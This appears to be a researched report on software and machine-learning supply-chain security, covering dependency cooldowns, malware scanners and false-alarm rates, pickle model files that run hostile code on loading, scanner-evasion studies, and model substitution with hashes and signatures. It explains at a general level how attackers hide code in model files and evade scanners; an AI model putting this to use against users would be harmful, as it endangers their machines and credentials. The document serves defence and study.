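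Few projects chose to delay updates before their tools did so by default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates. Only 135 adopted its cooldown, which delays updates to new releases, between July 2025 and April 2026, and most of the settings they kept were for seven days. In the summer of 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default.

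A waiting period can also fail without warning. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how a contributor to Nx, a JavaScript build tool, installed a malicious package in May 2026 that was 77 minutes old. The project required a seven-day wait, but its pinned version of the package manager pnpm was too old to support the setting and ignored it. Credentials stolen through the package contributed to a malicious release of an Nx product a week later. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that newer versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognise. Recent versions of pnpm also wait one day by default, but they will install a newer release if no older one fits the request, unless the user sets the wait explicitly.

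### The cost in delayed security fixes

The most serious objection to waiting is that it delays security fixes. A team that refuses all new releases for a week stays exposed for a week to any flaw the latest release fixes, and attackers may read the fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, therefore skip the wait when there is a published security advisory against the installed version.

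This exception works only if an advisory exists. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) finds that maintainers often release security fixes without labelling them as such, so a tool holds them back like ordinary updates.

In practice, waiting a few days before installing an update adds little to the delay most projects already have. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Maven, the main registry for Java. Some maintainers release a fix before they disclose the flaw, which gives users a chance to update before attackers hear of it. Users mostly miss this chance because they update on a routine schedule, and most of the delay passes before anyone proposes the update. For other flaws, the fix appears weeks or months after disclosure, and no update policy can help with that. A short wait therefore matters mainly to the few teams that would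 otherwise install every update at once. For them, a three-day wait with an exception for fixes listed in security advisories seems a good compromise, provided somebody can override it when a fix without an advisory turns out to be urgent.

### Scanners that read the code

A static scanner searches a package's code and metadata without running it. It has difficulty telling malicious packages from legitimate ones because both call the same functions. For example, build tools and credential stealers both start other programs and contact servers.

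Guo and colleagues tested 11 scanners for npm, some in several variants, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless package versions. Packj flags nearly anything capable of harm, so it caught 98.7% of the malware but also flagged 6,234 of the harmless packages. GuardDog, from the company Datadog, looks for stronger evidence, such as data that flows from a sensitive source to a network connection. It caught 89.9% with about 180 false alarms. IntelGuard, which gives a language model descriptions of known malware to compare the code with, caught 93.8% with 108 false alarms. SocketAI used the same language model without those descriptions and caught only 44.4%. Part of that gap may arise because Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description.

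GuardDog's results may be somewhat inflated, because the experts who labelled the malware used GuardDog and another of the tested tools to find the code they judged. The attackers had also made no attempt to evade detection in four fifths of the malware, presumably because npm did not scan packages before publication. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) rewrote malicious Python packages to do the same thing with different code. The rewritten packages evaded several leading detectors 87% of the time.

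Scanners also become less effective as malware changes. SAP_DT, a detector trained on examples, caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% of that from 2023. The newer malware was simpler and looked more like ordinary code. GuardDog recovered from a similar drop because its developers kept updating its rules.

### How many alarms are real

Guo and colleagues used almost equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages, but nearly every release in a registry is harmless, so a larger share of alarms there would be false. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, and a scanner detects 95% of malicious releases and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Among a million releases, it would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, would be real.

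If p is the share of releases that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is very small, f affects this share far more than d does. In the example, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would find five more malicious releases but barely change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half the alarms real.

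The table applies this formula to the results of Guo and colleagues, again assuming one malicious release in 10,000.

| Scanner | Malware caught | Harmless packages flagged | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, reading code | 98.7% | 85.5% | 1 in 8,700 |
| Packj, running code | 95.5% | 63.9% | 1 in 6,700 |
| IntelGuard | 93.8% | 1.5% | 1 in 160 |
| GuardDog | 89.9% | 2.5% | 1 in 270 |
| SocketAI | 44.4% | 0.7% | 1 in 160 |
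| SAP_DT | 65.6% | 0.07% | 1 in 11 |

The real figures are probably somewhat better, because the harmless packages in this test were popular, and popular packages tend to set off more false alarms than small ones. Malware may also be more common than one in 10,000. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) cites a count of 891 pieces of malware on PyPI in 2025, when people uploaded 3.9 million files. That is roughly one per 4,400 files. But the rate is likely to be much lower for updates to the established packages a team already uses, since most malware on PyPI arrives as new projects.

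Two field tests show that a scanner can be useful if it is tuned for few false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues set theirs to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and ran it on 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days. Each day it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its alarms were real. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a scan of 64,348 packages that flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. Most of the false alarms were test uploads. Neither test measured how much malware its scanner missed, because nobody checked the packages it passed. PyPI started a scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms.

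A company has an easier task than a registry because it only needs to check the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues also ran their detector on 1,596 packages used by a large software company, with its threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate. The detector raised 1.24 false alarms a day, which a security team can review in minutes.

### Running the package first

Running a package in a sandbox shows what its code does, even if the code looks harmless. But the test detects malware only if the malicious code runs, and that code may run only when a program calls a function that the test never calls. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a tool that tests each package the way one particular program uses it.

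Preflight reads a program's source code and lists the packages it imports and the functions it uses from them. It takes the exact version of each package from the lock file and rejects unpinned ones. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then writes a short test that calls those functions, and a conventional program checks that the test calls all of them. Preflight installs the package and runs the test in a locked-down container, where a dummy server receives its network requests. It records which addresses the package tries to contact, which programs it starts, which secrets it reads and which files it leaves behind.

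It then does the same with the previous version, if a trustworthy one exists, and keeps only the new behaviour. A fixed rule turns these differences into a verdict of clean if there are no critical findings, suspicious if there is one and malicious if there are two or more, though a sufficiently serious result from a static scan can override this. Preflight then signs a certificate for that program and lock file, and a separate checker lets the program start only if the verdict is clean.

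Jandali and colleagues tried Preflight on four real attacks, using LiteLLM in two ways.

| Package and use | Compared with | Critical findings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, as a client | 1.82.6 | None | Clean |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, as a proxy server | 1.82.6 | 2 addresses, 12 programs | Malicious |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | 8.3.40 | 3 addresses, 3 paths to one program | Malicious |
| ctx 0.2.2, a small utility library | 0.1.2 | 3 addresses | Malicious |
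| DurableTask, a workflow library | Nothing | 3 addresses | Malicious |

The verdict on DurableTask is weaker than it looks because two of the three network addresses counted against it belonged to the sandbox itself (the dummy server and the container's own name service). Without them, only one critical finding remains, and the verdict under Preflight's rule would have been "suspicious". The test also detected neither of the behaviours that the researchers had predicted for this malware. Sandbox addresses may have been counted for ctx too, since the paper describes one new network address but counts three. Ultralytics would have failed without any addresses, but only because the rule counts three paths to the same download program as three findings.

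One of the four malicious verdicts came from a test the researchers had not originally planned. Their planned LiteLLM test ran the client and returned a clean verdict. They added an exploratory test of the proxy, which is where the malware was. Someone facing an unknown attack would not know which component contained the malware.

To see whether calling functions helps, Jandali and colleagues tested Ultralytics and ctx again by only importing them. Preflight classified both as clean, although the function-level tests had exposed both. In each package, the malicious code ran when a program created a certain object. Importing a package can therefore miss real malware, but two cases can't show how often this happens. Many other attacks run during installation, where a simpler test would also catch them. The experiment also doesn't show that a language model has to write the tests, since hand-written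 tests that call the same functions might work equally well.

Preflight raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages related to AI and data. A tool with a 3% false-alarm rate would still pass 100 such tests in a row about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with any rate up to about 3%. The packages were not a random sample, so even that limit may not hold for other packages. At a 3% rate, and with one malicious release in 10,000, only about one alarm in 300 would be real, even if Preflight caught every malicious release. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would require testing about 30,000 harmless packages without a false alarm. A team that checks 100 updates a month would have about three needless reviews at a 3% rate, which is tolerable.

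### When a clean verdict covers only one program

The clean verdict on the LiteLLM client is correct in a narrow sense, because the client never loaded the proxy component that contains the malware. But the credential stealer is still on the machine, and it will run if a colleague starts the proxy from the same installation. Preflight's certificate does not cover the colleague's program, but this helps only if the colleague uses the checker. Preflight may also miss plugins that a program loads or functions it chooses while running, because Preflight works by reading the source code.

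The startup file in version 1.82.8 ran the malware whenever Python started, regardless of which functions a program called. Jandali and colleagues did not test that version. Preflight might well have caught it, because its test starts Python inside the sandbox, which would have triggered the malware. But Preflight looks for differences between recordings of the old and new versions of a package, so it could miss such code in a dependency installed with both versions, because the dependency's behaviour would appear in both recordings.

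A verdict limited to one program can therefore justify rejecting a package, but it is not a safe reason to install one. If Preflight finds new malicious behaviour in any program's use of a package version, a team should block that version everywhere. A clean result for one program should not override a warning from another source.

### Keeping credentials away

When the other defences fail, the damage depends on what the malicious code can reach. Code that runs during installation normally has all the permissions of the person who installs it. In August 2025, an installation script in a compromised version of Nx stole developers' credentials and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. Guo and colleagues found that 72% of the malicious npm packages they collected used installation scripts. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm has run these scripts only for packages the user has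 approved, as Trent (2026) explains in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*. This restriction would not stop malware that runs only when a program imports the package. Python's installer, pip, can still run a package's build code with the user's permissions.

A build pipeline can download and install dependencies in one step, on a machine without secrets, and publish in a separate step that holds the credentials but runs no third-party code. LiteLLM's pipeline lacked this separation in March. This defence does not depend on recognising malware, so false alarms and new ways of disguising malware do not weaken it.

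This defence is harder to apply to a running service. A LiteLLM proxy needs both the keys to model providers and a network connection, which are also what an attacker needs. Its operator can allow connections only to those providers, which would have blocked connections to the attackers' server in March. But an attacker may send the data through a permitted service, as the Nx attackers did with GitHub. Keys with low spending limits and short lifetimes limit the loss further.

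Package maintainers can also limit what attackers can do with stolen credentials. Npm and crates.io, the registry for Rust, let a project refuse uploads that use a publishing token. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, this setting would have stopped the 20 malicious releases for which the attacker had only a token, but not the other 21, for which the attacker had taken over a maintainer's whole account.

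## Why can loading a model file run hostile code, and do scanners catch it?

Loading a model file can run hostile code because many models come as pickle files. A pickle file is a small program that Python runs to rebuild the model, so any attacker's code in it runs during loading, before the model is used. Most developers know that a package can do harm, but the risk is less obvious with a model file because nearly all of it is numbers.

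### How a pickle file rebuilds a model

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. A model is made of nested objects, such as layers, settings and tables of numbers. When a developer saves the model with pickle, Python writes a list of instructions for rebuilding these objects. When a user loads the file, a simple interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions in order. Most kinds of instruction create a number, a piece of text or a list, or put one object inside another, but a few fetch a function by name from any library on the machine and call it.

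Pickle needs function calls because Python cannot rebuild every object by copying its contents. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a table of weights whose numbers are in a separate file. The saved model contains the name of a function that reads such files, and Python calls that function during loading. Python does not check whether the function has anything to do with models, so a malicious file can name one that runs operating-system commands with all the permissions of the person who loads the model. The remaining instructions may build a model that works normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. Researchers have warned about this publicly since 2011.

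A file's name does not always show that it contains a pickle. PyTorch's usual format, with endings such as .pt or .bin, is an archive with a pickle inside. Joblib and dill, two other common tools for saving Python models, extend pickle.

### Safetensors and other formats

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores only tables of numbers and a short description of them. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so loading a file cannot run code hidden in it. This protects the user's machine, but an attacker can still change the model's behaviour by replacing the numbers with those of a different model.

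The weights alone are not a complete model. The user also needs code that defines and connects the layers, and Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that a weights-only format moves the problem to the source of that code. Users who get the code from a well-known library are trusting that library, but those who get it from the model's own repository are again running a stranger's program. The vLLM flaw that let such code run against the operator's explicit setting could therefore affect a team even if all its weights were in safetensors.

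Other formats fall between these two. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) examined 15 formats and rated GGUF and ONNX as safe from code injection. GGUF is popular for running language models on ordinary computers, and ONNX is used to move models between frameworks. Both describe a model with a fixed set of operations. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) counts ONNX as unsafe because a file can contain text that a victim might be persuaded to run as a command. Almost any file is unsafe by that standard, so the rating in *Models Are Codes* is more useful.

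Models made with Keras, a library for building neural networks, can include a Lambda layer, which holds an arbitrary Python function. TensorFlow's SavedModel format includes operations that read and write files, and its developers warn against loading such models from untrusted sources. Newer Keras files and Skops, a format for models from the library scikit-learn, describe the model in JSON, a plain-text data format. But the loader uses names in the JSON to find and build Python objects, so safety depends on how well it checks them. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in these checks and related features of Keras and Skops that each let a model file run arbitrary code. The maintainers have fixed all six.

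Datasets can carry code too. Of the 176,386 datasets that Zhao and colleagues examined, 6,578 came with a loading script. At the time, Hugging Face's software ran these scripts by default when a user requested the dataset. Nine of the scripts were malicious, including one that stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Hugging Face planned to run such scripts only with the user's explicit permission.

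### How common malicious models are

Zhao and colleagues also provide the largest count of malicious models with a clear denominator. They ran a detector called MalHug for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts suspicious code from a model file without running it, traces how data moves through the code and compares it with known attack patterns. Hugging Face listed 760,999 models in July 2024, and the team could analyze 705,991 of them. They identified 91 as malicious, or about one in 7,800. Excluding the 133,058 repositories that contained no model, the rate was about one in 6,300. Of the 91, 76 used pickle files and 15 were Keras models with Lambda layers.

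Some of the 91 were researchers' experiments that did no direct harm. One account had uploaded ten of them labelled "for research use", but these connected to outside servers and would have given whoever ran the servers control of the user's machine. The count may still be too low, because it includes only what MalHug flagged, and Zhao and colleagues had no complete list of malicious models to test MalHug against.

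JFrog, which sells software security tools, found roughly a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, according to Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024). About 95% used PyTorch. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that many seemed to come from a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers may have made them. JFrog's count can't be converted to a rate without the number of models scanned, and it may well overlap with the MalHug count from a few months later.

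In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two more malicious models, which Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. Both opened a connection that let an outsider control the machine. The scanner checked that a pickle file was intact before checking it for hostile code. But Python executes a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so hostile code in a damaged file could run before the damage stopped the loading. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and corrected the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like tests of a method, which seems right because PyTorch's standard loading function would not have opened either of them.

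In 2024, Casey and colleagues found 14 malicious files among 12,973, or about one in 930. This rate is higher than MalHug's, but the two are not comparable because Casey and colleagues counted files, and a repository may hold several. Five of the 14 only opened a web browser, listed files or printed a message. The other nine contained the same code for taking over a machine.

Scanners flag far more models than have been confirmed malicious. By April 2025, Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories. That is nearly 4%, almost 300 times the rate of confirmed malicious models in the MalHug study. Most of the additional flagged models are probably harmless but use functions an attacker could also use. None of these counts measures how many people loaded a malicious model.

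### Five kinds of defence

Many scanners use a list of forbidden functions. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, reads the instructions in a file without running them and flags the file if they call a function on its list. Python itself has few obviously dangerous functions, but so many functions in other libraries call them internally that no such list is complete. Harmless models also call listed functions. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of one listed function, `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, and none was malicious.

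A loader can instead refuse every function that isn't on a permitted list. PyTorch's restricted "weights-only" loader permits little more than the functions that rebuild tables of numbers. Despite its name, it still reads pickle files. This approach blocks attacks that use unknown functions, but it also blocks harmless models that need an unlisted function.

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of permitted functions and classes for each library. It reads the library's source code, works out which kinds of object its models contain, and permits only what is needed to rebuild them. This takes about 14 seconds per library, and loading a model then takes about 2% longer. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes a harmless stand-in and stops the program only if the program tries to use it. The lists are much longer than they need to be. For one popular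 library, sentence_transformers, the models in the test imported five functions or classes, while the list permitted 1,087. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. Because PickleBall builds each list from the library's source code, a compromised library could also add its own hostile functions to the list.

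ModelTracer, a tool by Casey and colleagues, loads the model in a sandbox, records what it does, and looks for network connections, new programs and changes to file permissions.

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, February 2026) trains standard machine-learning models to classify files by the proportion of each kind of instruction they contain. The classifier's input does not include which functions a file calls. It takes less than a millisecond per file and needs no list of functions, but Ohayon and colleagues leave open how well it would work against an attacker who imitates the proportions found in harmless files.

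Kellas and colleagues tested four of the five tools on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, some from real attacks and some made for testing. Ohayon and colleagues trained SafePickle on their own files, then tested it on nearly the same collection of models.

| Defence | Malicious models stopped | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden functions (ModelScan) | 75 of 84 (89%) | 16 of 252 (6%) |
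| Sandbox (ModelTracer) | 44 of 84 (52%) | 0 of 252 |
| Permitted functions (PyTorch's restricted loader) | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 (38%) |
| Permitted functions per library (PickleBall) | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20%) |
| Learned classifier (SafePickle) | 93% | 39% |

### What the restricted loaders block

The two restricted loaders' perfect scores are more convincing than a scanner's would be. A scanner has to recognise an attack, so its score depends on which attacks are in the test. A restricted loader blocks any function that is not on its list of allowed functions, even if no attacker has been seen using it.

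Whether a harmless model is blocked depends almost entirely on the library it comes from. The 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader refused were all the models from four libraries: two for recognising objects in images, one for speech and one for analysing text. It loaded every model from the other twelve. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 but blocked two speech models that PyTorch's loader accepts. Kellas and colleagues chose their collection to cover many libraries, so 38% is not the share of models that an ordinary user would see refused. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 (15%) contained a model that PyTorch's loader would refuse.

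The share is smaller still for language models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested 3,000 popular text-generation models, and PyTorch's loader blocked 54, fewer than 2%. The study used only models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged, which probably lowered the figure. This selection also makes it less impressive that ModelScan and a similar tool, PickleScan, raised no false alarms on these models, since both are open-source relatives of scanners that the models had already passed. Fickling, which uses a stricter definition of normal, flagged 2,834 of the 3,000.

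A blocked model causes more trouble than a false alarm because the user cannot ignore it. Users complain, and some library maintainers respond by turning the restriction off for everyone. The text-analysis library flair turns it off in its own loading function, so its users lose the protection without choosing to. They can still use Hugging Face's scanner, but it marks some imports in a harmless flair model as suspicious.

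### Misses and false alarms

ModelTracer missed nearly half of the malicious models because it does not treat reading or writing files as suspicious. Casey and colleagues found 14 malicious files with it, so their count may be too low. They checked 383 random models by hand and found no missed attack, but even if the tool had missed 20 malicious files among the 12,973, a sample of that size would more likely than not have contained none of them. ModelTracer raised no false alarms in the test by Kellas and colleagues, but in the study by Casey and colleagues, 72 of the 86 files it flagged were harmless. Those files had opened a connection from the machine to itself and closed it at once.

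SafePickle did much better on files similar to its training data. When Ohayon and colleagues trained and tested it on their own collection, it detected 87.5% of the malicious files and raised false alarms on about 3% of the harmless ones. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which one more miss would have lowered the detection rate to 81%. On the other team's collection, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. A classifier trained on one collection may flag harmless files that use an unfamiliar library. Companies should therefore test such a classifier on the models they load before using it.

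Papers report very different results even for the same scanner. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged 6% of the harmless models, while Ohayon and colleagues, using nearly the same files, found that it flagged all of them. The two teams probably ran the scanner or read its output differently, so it is safer to compare results within one paper than between papers.

As with packages, false alarms outnumber real ones when malicious files are rare. Judging by the MalHug figures, roughly one pickle model in 4,800 is malicious. At that rate, given the results in the table, about one ModelScan alarm in 340 would be real. For SafePickle, it would be one in 170 using the false-alarm rate from its own collection, but only one in 2,000 using the rate from the other collection. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the files marked unsafe on Hugging Face are harmless. That means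 about one alarm in 50 is real, which is a higher share than in these calculations but still gives users little reason to take a warning seriously.

### What a "Safe" label on Hugging Face means

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the most severe result as the final label. Digregorio and colleagues tested this system in 2025 with six flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. Several weeks after the flaws became public, they uploaded one working, undisguised exploit for each, with Hugging Face's permission. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with no Lambda layer, a harmless one or a malicious one, each in both the old and new Keras formats. The malicious model in the old format was also one of the six exploits.

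| Uploaded files | Final label |
|---|---|
| Three Keras exploits | Two "Unsafe", one never labelled |
| Three Skops exploits | One "Unsafe", two "Safe" |
| Keras models with a malicious Lambda layer | Both "Unsafe" |
| Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer | Both "Unsafe" |
| Keras models without a Lambda layer | Both "Safe" |

Harmless Lambda layers in the comparison models received the same "Unsafe" label as malicious ones, so the label was a poor guide to what a layer did. Flagging every Lambda layer may still be a reasonable rule. Zhao and colleagues found only 72 Lambda layers in their whole scan and 15 malicious models that used one, so a warning about any Lambda layer would have been right about one time in five, a rate few scanners match.

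The two "Safe" labels are more worrying because no scanner on Hugging Face supported the Skops format, which Hugging Face itself had introduced as a secure way to share models. One scanner reported "No issue" and another "not a model", so a label such as "not checked" would have been accurate. Instead, the system labelled the files "Safe", although they run an attacker's code.

Combining scanners helped in one case. Protect AI's scanner caught a Keras exploit that JFrog's missed, and Protect AI had added a rule for this type of attack after the flaw became public. But using several scanners helps little when they all miss the same kind of attack.

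Reassuring labels and setting names influence what people are willing to load. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 when a setting called `safe_mode` was on. Nearly three quarters said that a hub with security scanners would make them more comfortable. But Google's security team told the researchers that it did not consider `safe_mode` reliable enough to be a security boundary.

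### Attacks designed to evade scanners

Two research teams have written attacks to get past these defences. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that the best of four scanners missed 89% of 133 risky functions, and the other three missed nearly all of them. The strongest of three attacks by Pradhan and colleagues evaded five open-source tools 63% of the time on average and PyTorch's restricted loader 96% of the time, but it works only if the victim takes a further step.

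These rates are much worse than the 11% of attacks that ModelScan missed in the table, because they measure something different. Attackers on Hugging Face have mostly used methods that any scanner checks for. Apart from `getattr`, most of the risky calls that Zhao and colleagues list for pickle files went to three notorious functions for running code or commands. Known malware is also easier to detect than malware in general, because researchers usually find it with a scanner.

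In an evasion study, by contrast, researchers look for whatever the scanners do not cover. The 89% figure shows how many ways past the scanner remain for an attacker who looks for them. It gives every function equal weight, whether or not any attacker has ever used it, so it is not the chance that the next malicious model will get through. An attacker can test a model against an open-source scanner before uploading it. Defenders can adapt too, and Protect AI upgraded its scanner after Liu and colleagues reported their findings.

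Detection rates on known malware are the better guide for a team that downloads popular models and has no particular reason to expect a targeted attack. A company that holds valuable secrets should plan for an attacker who has studied its scanner, and should load untrusted pickle files only on a machine without credentials.

### Formats and defaults in late 2026

PyTorch's restricted loader has been the default since version 2.6, and Pradhan and colleagues confirm that it still was in July 2026. Some popular libraries need it turned off, including FastAI and Ultralytics, the image-recognition library whose package attackers compromised in 2024. In Keras, `safe_mode` is on by default, and since version 3.11.3 it also covers the older file format, where it previously had no effect. Many users don't have these fixes. When Digregorio and colleagues checked download figures in 2025, Keras versions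 from 2023 were still downloaded more often than most newer ones.

Pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 45% contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only as a pickle. Many of the other repositories with pickle files keep an old pickle beside a safetensors copy, and the pickle is still dangerous if a program loads it. In the most recent upload counts, Ohayon and colleagues report more than 1.3 million pickle files over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files.

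These upload counts overstate pickle's importance for model weights. A widely used training library automatically saves its settings as a small pickle file, so a model with safetensors weights can count toward both the pickle and safetensors totals. The major open-weight language models, such as Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, come as safetensors, but people who fine-tune them often upload this settings file with the new weights. The insurance team from the earlier example may therefore find a pickle file in the folder of a model it chose for its safe format. The team can delete the file unopened, because the model runs without it.

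## How can one model be swapped for another, and what do hashes and signatures detect?

A model in the safetensors format cannot run hidden code when it loads, but it may still be the wrong model. In artifact substitution, an attacker replaces the intended file with another under the same name or identity. The replacement can load without errors and answer most questions well, so its users have little reason to doubt it. Whether a hash or signature reveals the swap depends on where the swap happens.

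| Where the swap happens | Does a hash of the genuine file reveal it? | Does the maker's signature reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike account on a model hub | Yes | Yes, if the user checks who signed |
| Old account name registered by a stranger | Yes | Yes, unless the signing identity changed hands too |
| Name moved to another version | Yes | Only if the maker never signed that version |
| Storage or transit | Yes | Yes |
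| Conversion or compression | No | No |
| Wrapper code around the weights | Only if the hash covers the wrapper | Only if the signature covers the wrapper |
| Provider that runs the model for the user | No | No |

### Names that lead to the wrong model

A model's address on Hugging Face combines an owner's name with a model's name. An attacker can register an owner name that resembles a well-known company's and upload an altered copy of that company's model there. The attacker can also sign the copy under their own identity. A program that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept it, so the user has to specify which signer they expect.

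An attacker may even obtain a model's real address. If a hub lets strangers register the name of a deleted account, the new owner can put a different model at an address that other people's programs still contain. Datasets that consist of lists of links have a similar weakness. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites earlier research in which attackers could change such a dataset by buying an expired domain name that its links still used. In 2023, any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write access could change every model the organisation owned, according to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023), so an attacker with one stolen login could have replaced those models without taking over an address.

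Model names, like package names, routinely come to refer to new versions. Pinning a revision prevents an unexpected change, provided the software loads the pinned revision. A signature gives less protection because the maker may have signed many versions. An attacker who controls the name can point it back to an old version with a known flaw, and the signature will still be valid.

### A hash from a compromised page

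Suppose a download page offers a model and lists its hash as ba78 (real hashes are much longer). An attacker breaks into the page, replaces the model, and changes the listed hash to that of the replacement, 2cf2. A user who downloads the file and computes its hash also gets 2cf2, so the check passes, but it confirms only that the attacker's file arrived undamaged. Someone who had recorded ba78 before the attack could detect the replacement by comparing the two hashes.

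The attacker cannot sign the replacement with the maker's key. But checking a signature requires the maker's public key, and if the user takes that key from the same page as the model, the attacker can replace the key too. The user needs to learn from a separate source whose signature to expect.

### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025 and published the signature format as a specification in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature that covers a whole set of files, such as a model's weights, settings and tokenizer.

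The tool first computes a hash of every file. It then writes each hash and its file's path into a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.

The maker then signs the manifest with a private key, a company certificate, or Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. With Sigstore, the maker logs in through an identity provider, and the service issues a short-lived certificate that links the signature to that login. The maker has no long-lived key for a thief to steal, but someone who takes over the login can sign as the maker.

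Sigstore also records the signature and the identity in a public log. The log does not prevent misuse, but makers who check it can discover signatures they never made.

Finally, the user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature against the identity and identity provider the user named. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends these checks every time somebody uses the model, including when a hub receives it and when a team builds another model on it.

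*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, treats a signature as a claim somebody makes about a model. It leaves users to decide whose claims to trust, since a maker may have signed a model that was already bad.

### How many models carry a signature

A 2023 study of Hugging Face found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. These signatures covered individual commits, which are recorded changes to a repository, and did not use the newer OpenSSF format. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the website's "verified" mark to check signatures. That mark is little help to a user who fears that Hugging Face itself is compromised.

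NVIDIA signs the files in its NGC model catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026). HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF specification, says NGC and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. There seems to be no published count of OpenSSF signatures on Hugging Face, so it is unclear how far the figure has risen since 2023.

### Checking weights on the GPU

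A check at download misses later changes to the file. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. Checking before every use would catch tampering with stored files, but it takes time. Hashing GPT2-XL, a small model by current standards with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Some systems also load weights straight from storage into the GPU, bypassing the processor that would compute the hash.

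Sentry, presented in October 2025, hashes a model's weights on the GPU after they arrive there. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains, which forms a structure called a Merkle tree. Sentry compares the final hash with the one the model's maker signed through Sigstore.

The fastest GPU version was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on the CPU and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for the 8.6 GB GPT2-XL. The highest figure is for SHA3, a hash function that ordinary CPUs compute slowly. For SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions for, the speedup on the same GPU was at most 30 times. The CPU method also hashed each file from beginning to end, although the test machine had 64 cores, so a parallel CPU method would probably narrow the gap.

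Datasets need a different kind of hash because training programs shuffle the data and often mix several sources. Sentry hashes each example and adds the result to a running total for its source, so the order of the examples does not affect the total. With small batches, authentication took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare an image dataset and 5% for a text dataset, compared with 41% and 76% on the processor. But Sentry cannot complete the total until it has hashed every example, so a training program that uses each batch as it arrives will have learned from any tampered data before the check fails.

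Gan and Ghodsi assume an attacker who can alter files on the hub, in transit or on the user's disk at any time before they reach the GPU. They also assume that the signing and verifying machines are secure and that the system linking keys to identities works. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. Its model hash covers the weights but not the code and settings around them.

### Untouched weights in a changed wrapper

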